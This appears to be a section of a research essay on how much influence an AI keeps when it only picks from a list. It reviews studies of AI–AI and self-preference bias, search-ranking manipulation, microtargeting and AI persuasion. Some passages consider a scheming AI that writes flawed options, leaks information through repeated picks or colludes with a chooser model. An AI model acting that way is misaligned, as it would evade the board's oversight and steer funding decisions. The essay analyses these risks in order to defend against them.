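The officer can deal with position effects by asking the question several times in different orders. Suppose the AI picks whichever proposal is listed first 30% of the time and its real favourite otherwise. With one fixed order, the same proposal always gets that 30%. If there are 20 proposals and the officer asks 20 times, moving the top proposal to the bottom after each round, every proposal comes first exactly once. The real favourite then wins about 14 rounds, and no rival can win more than one.

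The officer can also vary the question, swap long titles for plain ones and take out fashionable words. If the same proposal keeps winning, the choice doesn't depend on these details. If the winner changes with each version, the proposals are probably close, and the board would do better to decide for itself than to treat the last answer as a recommendation.

Offering "none of these" removes the forced choice, but the officer should test whether the AI uses the entry sensibly. In Góral's experiment, warning models that the answer might be missing raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's objections from almost none to 99% but barely affected GPT-4o. Earlier work cited in the same paper found that a "none of the above" option often makes models less accurate. Models can also choose the entry too often. In one of Gringras's set-ups, another copy of the model reviewed each answer for bias and other faults,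 and accuracy on questions whose passage contained the answer fell from 85% to 68%. When he made the request to look for bias more insistent, models chose "cannot be determined" more often, even when the passage settled the matter. A foundation that tells its AI to be very careful might find that the AI rejects every proposal. Testing the AI on one list of plainly bad proposals and another with an obvious winner would show whether it uses "none of these" too rarely or too often.

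These precautions work on an AI that is unintentionally swayed by how the list is presented. They do little against one with aims of its own, which can find the proposal that serves those aims in any order and under any title. Asking repeatedly helps such an AI if people see each reply, because 20 picks can carry 20 times as much information as one. A program should therefore count the picks and show the board only the winner, or report that no proposal clearly won.

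## Experiments in which another AI wrote the options

A list limits an AI only if whoever writes it is independent of the chooser and able to judge the entries. The foundation's applicants and programme officer are independent of the AI and can judge most proposals, which is why flawed options have so far been rare accidents. If an AI writes the list, neither condition can be assumed. The np limit on a hostile chooser helps only while flaws are rare, and an AI that writes the entries controls how common they are. It could write 20 proposals that all serve some purpose of its own. Even if the board then ignored the chooser and drew a proposal by lot, which would make the selection effect zero, the winning proposal would still serve that purpose.

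Checking the entries also becomes about as hard as checking open answers, because a proposal that an AI wrote is an open answer. The officer reads it rather than the board, and has more time than the board would, but someone who can't find a hidden defect in an AI's essay won't find it in an AI's proposal either. With 20 proposals, the officer has 20 such texts to check.

People can write the options while an AI picks, as at the foundation so far. An AI can write them while people pick, as with AI-written Community Notes, which are corrections that users of the social network X rate. Or one AI can write the options and another can pick. A foundation can end up with AI both writing proposals and picking among them without anyone deciding on this, because applicants can ask a chatbot to draft their proposals.

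### When one AI writes and another picks

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour things that a language model has described. They collected 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plots from Wikipedia, all written by people. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote their own versions. For each product, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a plain list of features, and each model wrote a new description from the title and that list. For each paper, each model wrote a new abstract from the full text and was told to keep it about as long as the original.

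The same five models then chose between the human version and the AI version. They had to recommend one product, one paper for a literature review or one film to buy, and they saw each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made the same kinds of choice without knowing who had written each version.

| Item described | Writer of the AI version | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
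|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for papers and small or absent for films. The film result is harder to interpret because the models wrote their plot summaries from only the title and year, so the two versions may have differed in content as well as style.

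The human figures come from only six people for each kind of item, and the comparison wasn't quite even. The people could say they had no preference, while the models apparently had to choose. The prompt in an earlier version of the paper, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), told the models that their client wanted a decision even if the products were more or less identical. That version also gives the raw counts. People chose GPT-3.5's abstracts 114 times and the originals 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. Laurito and colleagues reported this as 46% for the AI, but it is 53% without the ties. Leaving out ties moves the figure for GPT-4's product descriptions only from 28% to 30%. If the 2025 figures treat ties the same way, the gap for papers is a few points smaller than it looks, but ties don't explain the gap for products.

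Position effects probably hide some of the models' preference. In an example from Laurito and colleagues, a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of who wrote it, and picks the AI's text in 90% of the remaining cases. Because each pair appears in both orders, the model seems to choose the AI's text only 58% of the time.

*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025), a letter to the journal, questions whether the models' preference for AI-written text amounts to discrimination against people. The models weren't told who wrote each text, so they may have reacted to its style. Yu also suggests that some of the human texts may have been less polished, in which case part of the preference would reflect a real difference in quality. If models have learned what effective writing looks like, it isn't clear whether to correct the preference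 or give more people access to AI writing help.

Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that online sellers often pay professionals to write descriptions and that academics work hard on their abstracts. They had also measured the bias as the amount by which the models' preference exceeded people's, so writing that both preferred equally would not count. They accepted that the models might be responding to style, but thought this just as bad, because the style of a description is a poor guide to the product. Their reply is convincing for products. For papers, people also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts, and the remaining gap between models and people is small enough that a larger group of human judges could change it.

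### Whether a model favours its own writing

If the foundation's chooser is GPT-4, it might favour proposals that any AI wrote, or only those that GPT-4 wrote. The difference matters because the foundation could deal with a preference for GPT-4's own writing by using different models to write and to pick the proposals.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the data from Laurito and colleagues to separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference for AI text in general. The same five models served as writers and choosers, which gives 25 combinations for each kind of item, and in five of them a model judges its own text. Żatuchin compared the average for those five with the average for the other 20. Each model appears once as writer and once as chooser among the five, so a writer whose text every chooser favors, or a chooser that favors all AI text,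 doesn't affect the difference.

For products, models chose their own text over the human one 78.8% of the time and other models' text over the human one 77.5% of the time, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The difference was −1.0 points for papers, 5.4 for films and 1.9 over all three. Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways, and the difference was at least as large in 17 of them, so chance could easily have produced it.

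The models did share a preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, which each model picked between 77% and 95% of the time. A five-point advantage for a model's own writing would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but a three-point advantage could easily have been missed. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he says readers should weigh the analysis with that in mind. Anyone can recompute his numbers from the public counts.

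Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, seem to have found the opposite. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common and replaced only the summary at the top with one that a model wrote from the rest of the résumé. The model then compared its own summary with the person's and picked the one it judged stronger. After controls for qualities such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the larger models had a "self-preference bias" of 67% to 82%. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), gave 68% to 88%.

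These percentages are the gap between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks the other, so 82% means it picks its own 91 times in 100. The preference also held when human judges thought the person's summary was better.

Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring for 24 occupations. A model chose four résumés from a set of ten, five with summaries it had written and five with summaries the candidates had written. It was 23% to 60% more likely to choose résumés with its own summaries. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

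The studies seem to conflict mostly because they compared different things. The hiring figures compare a model's own text with a person's, and they would be just as high if the model favored every AI's writing equally. Żatuchin's method subtracts that general preference. Xu and colleagues made the closer comparison in a separate test, where three models chose between their own summaries and another model's. The table shows how often each model picked the summary named first, converted from their results before any controls for quality.

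| Model choosing | DeepSeek-V3's over GPT-4o's | DeepSeek-V3's over Llama 3.3's | GPT-4o's over Llama 3.3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 85% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 70% | not tested | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 53% | 49% |

GPT-4o picked DeepSeek's summaries over its own even more often than DeepSeek did, which would be expected if the two models had similar preferences. DeepSeek also strongly preferred its own summaries to Llama's. This looks more like self-preference, because Llama hardly favored DeepSeek's summaries. But Llama was nearly indifferent in both of its comparisons, so it may have lacked strong preferences.

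After the controls for quality, DeepSeek still picked its own summaries about 56 to 58% of the time, while the other two models showed little or no preference for their own. When Xu and colleagues used human judgments of quality instead, they found no statistically significant self-preference in any of the three. The uncertainty is wide because just 18 people made these judgments, each comparing 30 pairs.

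Other differences in design may explain the rest. The hiring study compared two AI texts directly, whereas the data Żatuchin used compared each AI text with a human one, so a preference between AI texts could show only indirectly, in how often each beat the human version. The hiring models were also asked which summary was stronger, so the writing was part of what they had to judge, while the shopping models were asked which product to buy.

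Żatuchin showed that he too would have found a highly significant preference for a model's own writing if he had treated each of the thousands of choices as separate evidence. That would have been a mistake, because results varied much more between combinations of models than between choices within one combination. In their comparison between AIs, Xu and colleagues based their statistical tests on thousands of résumé pairs but only three models, so their results are good evidence about how DeepSeek-V3 treats these résumés but weak evidence about models in general.

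Self-preference may be stronger when a text contains a model's own beliefs. Żatuchin applied his method to an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which four models answered questions using two passages, one found by a search and one written by a model. The models favoured their own passages about 15 points more than passages written by others, and favoured a sibling model's passages nearly as much as their own. A passage a model writes to answer a question repeats what the model already believes, so the model naturally tends to favour it. An AI that drafts grant proposals also includes its own views of what works, so if the same model then chooses among them, it may favour proposals that share its mistakes.

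### What a shared taste does to a list of 20

To see what this would do to the foundation's list, suppose the chance that the AI picks an entry is proportional to a weight, and that an entry's weight doesn't depend on which other entries are on the list. Two of the 20 proposals are AI-written and have a weight of 2 each. The other 18 have a weight of 1. The AI then picks one of the two AI-written proposals with probability

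(2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 18 × 1) = 4/22, or 18%.

Without the preference it would be 10%.

An AI-written entry with a weight of 2 is chosen over a human-written one two times in three, close to the 66% for GPT-3.5's product descriptions. GPT-4's 89% corresponds to a weight of about 8. If two of 20 entries had that weight and the rest were human-written, one of the two would be chosen 47% of the time.

These figures are probably too high for real proposals. In the experiments, both texts described the same product, so the models could compare almost nothing except the writing. If proposal 7 would plainly help twice as many people as any other, its style should matter much less. The simple assumption also ignores that an AI may pick the same favourite every time. The figures fit best when several proposals are about equally good, which is also when the board would find it hardest to tell that style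 decided the choice.

Applicants would notice the advantage of using an AI. If one of them uses an AI and the other 19 don't, that applicant's chance rises from 5% to 9.5%. If 19 use one, the remaining applicant's chance falls to 2.6%. Once all 20 use an AI, each has a 5% chance again but now pays for the writing. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax". The foundation would then also have a list written entirely by AIs, which it never asked for.

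### When an AI writes and people pick

People may be better protected if they do the picking themselves. The largest test of this used the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help groups find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), members of small groups in the UK each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted statements for the group, and the members ranked them. The members then wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the system drafted revised versions for them to rank.

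The members ranked only a few of the drafts. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model writes many drafts, 32 for example. Another model predicts how each member would rank all of them, based on the opinion that member wrote, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings. People then rank the top four, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). With 32 drafts, the system would have rejected 28 before anybody saw them.

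The study's 5,734 participants generally preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements. Tessler's 2024 article reports that groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions.

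Tessler and colleagues found that the simulated election did more than the drafting to produce statements that people endorsed. This counts against the idea that people keep control as long as they make the final choice. The system influenced the outcome largely by selecting which four drafts people would see. If a group could have settled on either of two compromises, its members would have seen the one the model predicted they would like.

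The voting rule gives influence to whoever designs the system. Suppose three members would rate one statement 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and another 6, 6 and 6. A rule that adds up the scores picks the first statement, by 19 to 18, while one that protects the least satisfied member picks the second. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine used both kinds of rule. The 2024 version used rankings instead, partly because members can't gain from a ranking by exaggerating how strongly they feel. It represented majority and minority views fairly in the opening round but gave minority views extra weight after the criticisms.

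Unlike the foundation's board when it receives a number, the members could write down what was wrong with the winning statement, and the next list took their criticism into account. They approved of the revised statements more, even after Tessler and colleagues allowed for the extra effort the members had put in. A board that ranks four AI-drafted plans could also criticize the winning plan, and it could say that all four miss the point.

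Approval is a poor protection against flawed options, though, because training an AI to write what people endorse doesn't train it to avoid flaws. This matters less for a statement about the voting age than for a water-treatment plan with a hidden by-product. Members of a group can tell whether a statement expresses their opinions, but the board can't detect the by-product by reading the plan. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reviews philosophical critics who argue that people must also be able to trace and contest how the system has represented them.

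An AI that writes the options can influence the choice even if none of them is false or foolish. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries tended to be more positive than the reviews. If an AI summarised the 20 proposals and described some more warmly than others, the board could choose freely and still be swayed towards those proposals.

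In newer experiments, the AI helps a group discuss options that the AI didn't write. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 414 people discussed which of several candidates was best. Groups were best at bringing out the facts about the right candidate when the AI addressed the whole group. Even then, only half of the groups had two or more members who ended up with all the facts that set that candidate apart. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money between charities, which is close to the board's work. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both without an AI and with either of two kinds of AI help. An AI that helps people discuss a list has less control over it than one that writes it, but so far there's little sign that people are happier with the result.

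*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate in people's place. It argues that fewer people take part when they must still read, write and return as a discussion evolves. Using representatives removes that burden, but it also means people no longer judge what the AI has written.

### Keeping people's influence over the list

The simplest remedy is to accept only entries that people wrote, but this is hard to enforce. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked people whether a person or a language model had written the justification for a choice, and participants were right less than 75% of the time. If an officer did reach 75% on both kinds of text and two of the 20 proposals were AI-written, the officer would on average flag 1.5 of those two and 4.5 of the 18 human-written ones, so three in four accusations would be false.

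It is also unclear what "written by a person" should mean. In another version of the hiring experiment, Xu and colleagues asked models only to improve the wording of a person's summary. Most models still preferred the version they had revised, although less strongly. An applicant who had every idea and let a chatbot polish the sentences would keep much of the advantage. The rule is still worth having because a person who thought up the plan is less likely than an AI to have hidden something in it, but it does not remove the effect of style.

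Rewriting every entry in one style deals with that more directly. Żatuchin cites Z.-Y. Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that this reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. But an AI that does the rewriting becomes a list-writer. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a model asked to improve people's posts on contested subjects also shifted the opinions in them, moving posts towards being in favour on every subject except atheism. A model that rewrote 20 proposals could similarly make cautious ones sound confident, and the applicants might not see the change before the AI picked one.

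A form would be safer than a rewrite. Applicants could enter the cost, the number of people helped, the evidence and the main risk in separate boxes with strict length limits, leaving little prose to sway the AI. The form would lose whatever a good proposal can explain only in full sentences, so the foundation could have the AI shortlist from the forms and keep the full proposals for the board.

Telling the AI to disregard who wrote an entry is easy but works unevenly. When Xu and colleagues told their models to judge only the quality of the content, the bias fell from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. A vote between the main model and two very small ones worked better, bringing the bias below 31% for all three. However, two small models that picked at random would also have halved the bias, because they would often outvote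 the main model, and they would have halved its ability to recognise the better summary too. A foundation that uses a panel of this kind should therefore check that it still picks good proposals, as well as measuring the bias.

Labelling the AI-written entries could make them more or less likely to be chosen. Haverals (2025) found in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* that AI judges favour writing credited to a person, and more strongly than human judges do. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when the models saw ten predictions from each and had to bet on one of the two, they mostly bet on the algorithm, even if it had done worse. The officer can't predict from these results how a label would affect a grant proposal,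 and would do better to hide who wrote each proposal and how.

Using one model to write the options and another to choose does little to reduce bias from style, because the models in Żatuchin's analysis shared the same stylistic preferences. It helps more with shared false beliefs, since a chooser from another developer is less likely to have the drafter's mistaken view of how water treatment works. The two models should at least come from different families. Żatuchin cites work by Awuni and colleagues (2026) in which models favoured text from their own family by 3 to 8 points, even though no model judged its own output.

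Using separate models also makes deliberate cooperation harder, but these experiments can't show by how much. None of them planted a flawed option to test whether the chooser would notice it, or gave the writer and the chooser a shared aim. The foundation could run part of that test itself by taking a list of human-written proposals, having an AI draft a few more, and asking an engineer to add a serious but well-hidden defect to one of the drafts. If the chooser picks the defective draft more often than the same draft without the defect, something other than merit is affecting its choice, and the foundation should stop using that pair of models. If it picks both versions equally often, it either missed the defect or gave it no weight, and only the engineer's check protects the list.

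## Experiments on people: selected human-written text against free-text answers

If the foundation's AI picks proposal 7, its choice has an effect only if the board acts on it. Tests on language models can't measure whether people act on a choice, so the evidence has to come from experiments in which people read something and then gave an opinion, a vote or some money. Most of these experiments are about politics, where many people start out undecided and researchers can measure a change of mind within minutes. In some, an algorithm or a researcher could only select or reorder human-written texts, much as a chooser picks from a list, while in others an AI wrote its own replies.

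### Changing the order of search results

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on search order in 2015, and Epstein (2024) reprints them in written testimony for a hearing in Texas. Participants said which candidate they would vote for, researched the candidates on a mock search engine and then chose again. The search engine ranked results favouring the first candidate at the top for one group, results favouring the second at the top for another, and used an order that favoured neither for a control group.

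The first four experiments recruited Americans and used an old Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, whom most participants had barely heard of. The fifth recruited undecided voters during India's 2014 election and had three groups, one for each main candidate.

| Experiment | People | Rise in supporters of the promoted candidate | The same rise, per 100 people who saw a slanted order | Showed no awareness of the slant |
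|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, open slant | 102 | 48.4% | 22 | 75% |
| Laboratory, fourth result swapped | 102 | 63.3% | 28 | 85% |
| Laboratory, third result swapped | 102 | 36.7% | 16 | 100% |
| Online, all US states, third result swapped | 2,100 | 37.1% | 19 | 91% |
| India, real election | 2,150 | 10.6% | about 4 | 99.5% |

Epstein and Robertson's main measure is the third column, which makes the effect look larger than it is. In the large American sample, 701 of the 1,400 people who saw a slanted order already favoured the candidate it promoted, and 961 did afterwards. The increase of 260 is 37.1% of the original 701, but only about 19 in every 100 people who saw a slanted order. In India, about a third of the participants would by chance have been assigned an order that promoted their own favourite, so a rise of 10.6% comes to about 3.5 people in 100.

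Epstein and Robertson also report 19.8% for India, after leaving out 56 people who responded against the slant. That figure is best ignored, because dropping people who moved the wrong way would raise the average in any experiment. Their numbers imply that about 130 people switched to the promoted candidate and 56 switched away.

The slant in the rankings was easy to hide. Epstein and Robertson put one result that favoured the other candidate in fourth place in the second experiment, and in third place in the third. In the third experiment, no participants showed awareness of the slant, but the test was strict. People counted as aware only if they ticked a box saying that something about the rankings had bothered them and then mentioned bias in their comments.

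Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, found the effect on topics other than candidates, using the same method with 1,137 Americans who had no strong views on the topic they were given. Slanted results raised the number of people who took the promoted side by 25.0% on whether AI is useful or dangerous, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. Epstein led every search experiment described here and argues for permanent monitoring of what search companies show people, so a replication by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence than another from his own.

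These results matter if the foundation, as a compromise, has the AI rank all 20 proposals and lets the board read whichever it likes. People in the search experiments could also read whatever they liked, but they spent most of their time on the first page. A full ranking gives the board more information than a bare number, but the AI keeps much of its influence if the board starts at the top and stops when it gets tired.

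### Choosing a message for each reader

Suppose the foundation's staff have written 20 fundraising letters and the AI chooses which one each donor gets. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested something close to this with political advertisements, in work published in 2023. MIT News' *Study* summarises the work.

Researchers made video ads for two policies, a US citizenship bill and a universal basic income. In the first phase, over 23,000 people either watched one ad or read only basic information about the policy. A machine-learning model used their reactions to predict which ad would work best on each kind of person. In the second phase, over 5,000 new people saw the ad the model chose for them, the ad that had done best overall, an ad drawn at random, or only the basic information.

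The random group makes this design useful for thinking about lists, because the difference between the model's picks and a random draw is the effect of selection. The model's picks were more persuasive than both the random ad and the best single ad. Matching ads to one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single ad. Matching on further characteristics, such as age and moral values, did not increase persuasion further.

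That 70% gain is relative, so if the best single ad raised support by 3 points, the matched ads would raise it by about 5. The gain also differed a lot between the two policies.

Tappin and colleagues ran another experiment on a less common kind of campaign, in which the model could also choose which of a person's attitudes to target. They found no evidence that matching ads to people worked better than showing everyone the same well-tested ad, though it did work better than showing them untested ads.

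Suppose the foundation has equal numbers of rural and city donors. Letter A raises the average gift by £10 among rural donors and £4 among city donors, and letter B does the reverse. Sending everyone the same letter raises the average gift by £7, while sending each group the letter that works better on it raises it by £10. But if letter A works better on both groups, the AI gains nothing by matching letters to donors. An AI that picks from a list can gain from matching only to the extent that readers differ in which entry suits them and it knows how they differ.

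A system that can write its own text still has to meet the second requirement. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports an experiment in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to readers' politics and demographic details were, on average, no more persuasive than its best message for everyone. GPT-4 had to guess what would work, whereas Tappin's model had the reactions of 23,000 people. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that political campaigns rarely get feedback this good, while a company selling goods online can see who bought them. A chooser that learns from every reader's response could become quite persuasive even if people wrote every word it sends.

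### Moving posts in a social media feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran their experiment in people's own feeds on X rather than in a laboratory. They recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which scored each political post for hostile attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices.

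The feeds were unaltered for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra hostile posts at random positions for others. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly lie between 0.2 and 4.1 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

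The first treatment changed only the order of posts. It moved an average of 85 posts a day down the feed, and people saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group. The second changed both the order and the list of posts, adding about 11 a day from other participants' feeds. Adding a few posts may have had about as much effect as moving many, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

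By contrast, Piccardi and colleagues report that large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no evidence that replacing the ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one affected polarization or political attitudes. A chronological feed replaces the ranking system with a simple rule, so the finding suggests that the system's selection of posts had little effect on those outcomes.

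### Why some rearrangements matter more than others

Piccardi and colleagues think the chronological experiments changed too many things at once without changing enough of what matters. Posts that inflame people may be among the newest as well as the most popular, in which case changing the ranking rule barely affects how many of them a user sees. Their own treatment targeted the posts they expected to cause hostility. Similarly, an AI that ranks proposals by how well they are written could have almost no effect on which region gets the money, while one that favors a particular region could have a large effect when choosing from the same list.

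Readers' prior knowledge also matters. Participants in India rated their familiarity with the three candidates at about 8 out of 10, while Americans rated their familiarity with the Australian politicians at 1.9. Within the American sample, slanted results raised support by 39% among people who knew little about the candidates and by 19% among those who said they knew them well. Voters in India were also in the middle of a real campaign, with other people trying to persuade them every day. These two differences probably account for much of the gap between 37.1% and 10.6%, so 10.6% is the better guide to how a board of specialists would respond.

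Short experiments could overstate or understate the effect of longer exposure. Participants in the large American search experiment spent about five minutes on the mock search engine and answered immediately, before the effect could fade. Users of a real feed see a much weaker slant for much longer. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to content with the same slant can produce increasingly large shifts, which would make one-off experiments a poor guide to the influence of an AI that a foundation consults every year.

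Knowing about the slant may do little to protect readers. In the American search experiment, the 120 people who noticed it moved further towards the promoted candidate than the 1,280 who did not, by 45% against 36%, though the difference could be chance in so small a group. Epstein and Robertson suspect that people trust search rankings so much that a visible slant looks like confirmation. In Piccardi's experiment, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

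Telling people about the slant reduces its effect. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested warnings on 3,600 people in 39 countries, using the 2015 British election. Without a warning, the slanted order of search results raised the promoted candidate's support by 39.0%. A banner that named the favoured candidate cut this to 22.1%, and a further label on every result cut it to 13.8%. People who saw the warnings clicked on more of the lower results. Only an order that alternated between the two sides removed the effect entirely.

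A warning worked partly because readers had other information to use. A board that receives only the number 7, with a note that the AI tends to favour the capital, can discount the pick but has no other recommendation. Even when people have alternatives, warnings don't always work. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), people saw pop-up warnings about political ads matched to their personality, but the matched ads kept a persuasive advantage.

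### What makes an AI's own words persuasive

Experiments with free-text answers have become large. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. They found that further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring the conversation to the person mattered less.

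Both methods worked by getting the models to use more information. They also made the models less accurate, according to a check of 466,769 factual claims.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer set of experiments comparing AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. In the first three experiments, persuadees rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

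| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's side, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had voted on which policies to argue and had prepared for about eight hours each. Forty-three of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

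The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to about the same length and delay. Without those limits, it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The limits cut its factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Persuadees then rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. They also felt less understood, but that drop was only about half as large.

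Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This is a correlation among 13 averages, so it can't establish that the claims themselves persuaded people. People may have been impressed by the number of arguments, or a longer list may have been more likely to include one that suited them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

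The advantage also held for donations. In a fourth experiment, people who had talked with an AI or a professional canvasser could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Most of the persuasive effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants had chosen to take part and were paid, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes typing to a stranger about policy.

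### Which of these means a list takes away

Making the AI choose from a list takes away its greatest advantage, the ability to produce relevant claims faster than anyone can weigh them. If the AI can return only a number, such as 7, it makes no claims. If that number stands for a letter or proposal that the reader then reads, the claims in it come from the human who wrote it.

Staff can also check the letters' claims before donors read them. If each of the foundation's 20 letters contains 12 factual claims, about as many as the slowed-down AI made in a conversation, the staff have 240 claims to check, and they only have to do it once. If an AI instead held open conversations with 1,000 donors and made 37 claims in each, the staff would have 37,000 claims to check, and the donors would already have read them.

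This protection depends on how much text the AI can send. If it may send a donor ten letters, it can deliver 120 claims, more than three times as many as the unrestricted AI delivered in the experiment. A list-writer worried about persuasion should therefore limit how many entries each reader gets, as well as check the entries' content.

A list also prevents the AI from answering a reader's particular objection, but this may not reduce its persuasive power much. The slowed-down AI could still answer objections, and its conversations lasted as many turns as the unrestricted AI's, yet it lost its lead over the debaters. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports experiments in which a single generic message and several kinds of AI persuasion, including conversation, shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither conversation nor tailoring was shown to be better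 than the generic message. The AI wrote all of those messages, so the result is weak evidence about human-written ones.

Training for persuasion is harder to keep out, because a developer could train a chooser to pick whatever persuades, as Tappin's model learned to pick ads. The list limits how persuasive any one text can be, but it doesn't stop the AI from finding the most persuasive text on it for each person. A list also removes false claims only if somebody catches them first. Otherwise, a letter with a false statistic stays on the list, and Hackenburg's results suggest that readers wouldn't notice.

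### Putting the two kinds of influence on one scale

The 37.1% from the search experiment and the 13 points from the AI conversations measure different things, so they don't show that reordering is nearly three times as powerful. Suppose 20 people in 100 sit at 48 on a scale from 0 to 100, and something moves everybody up by 4 points. The average rises by only 4 points, but those 20 people cross the midpoint and change sides. Search experiments count people who change sides, and they recruit people who are likely to be near the middle.

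Epstein and Li also used a 10-point-wide rating scale, from 5 on one side to 5 on the other, which makes a fairer comparison possible. Slanted results moved people towards the promoted side by 0.96 points on the topic of AI and 1.21 points on fracking. These shifts are about 10% and 12% of the scale, compared with about 13% for an AI conversation and between 5% and 10% for the human persuaders.

On this measure, someone who can only reorder 30 existing web pages does about as well as a champion debater, and not much worse than an AI that writes whatever it likes. The comparison is rough because Epstein and Li excluded people with strong beliefs, who are presumably harder to move, and tested Americans in 2016, while Hackenburg and colleagues tested people in Britain almost ten years later. People who searched could also read whole web pages for up to 15 minutes, so the pages may have given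 them as much material as the AI's long replies. Even so, the comparison is evidence against assuming that an AI has little influence if it can't write.

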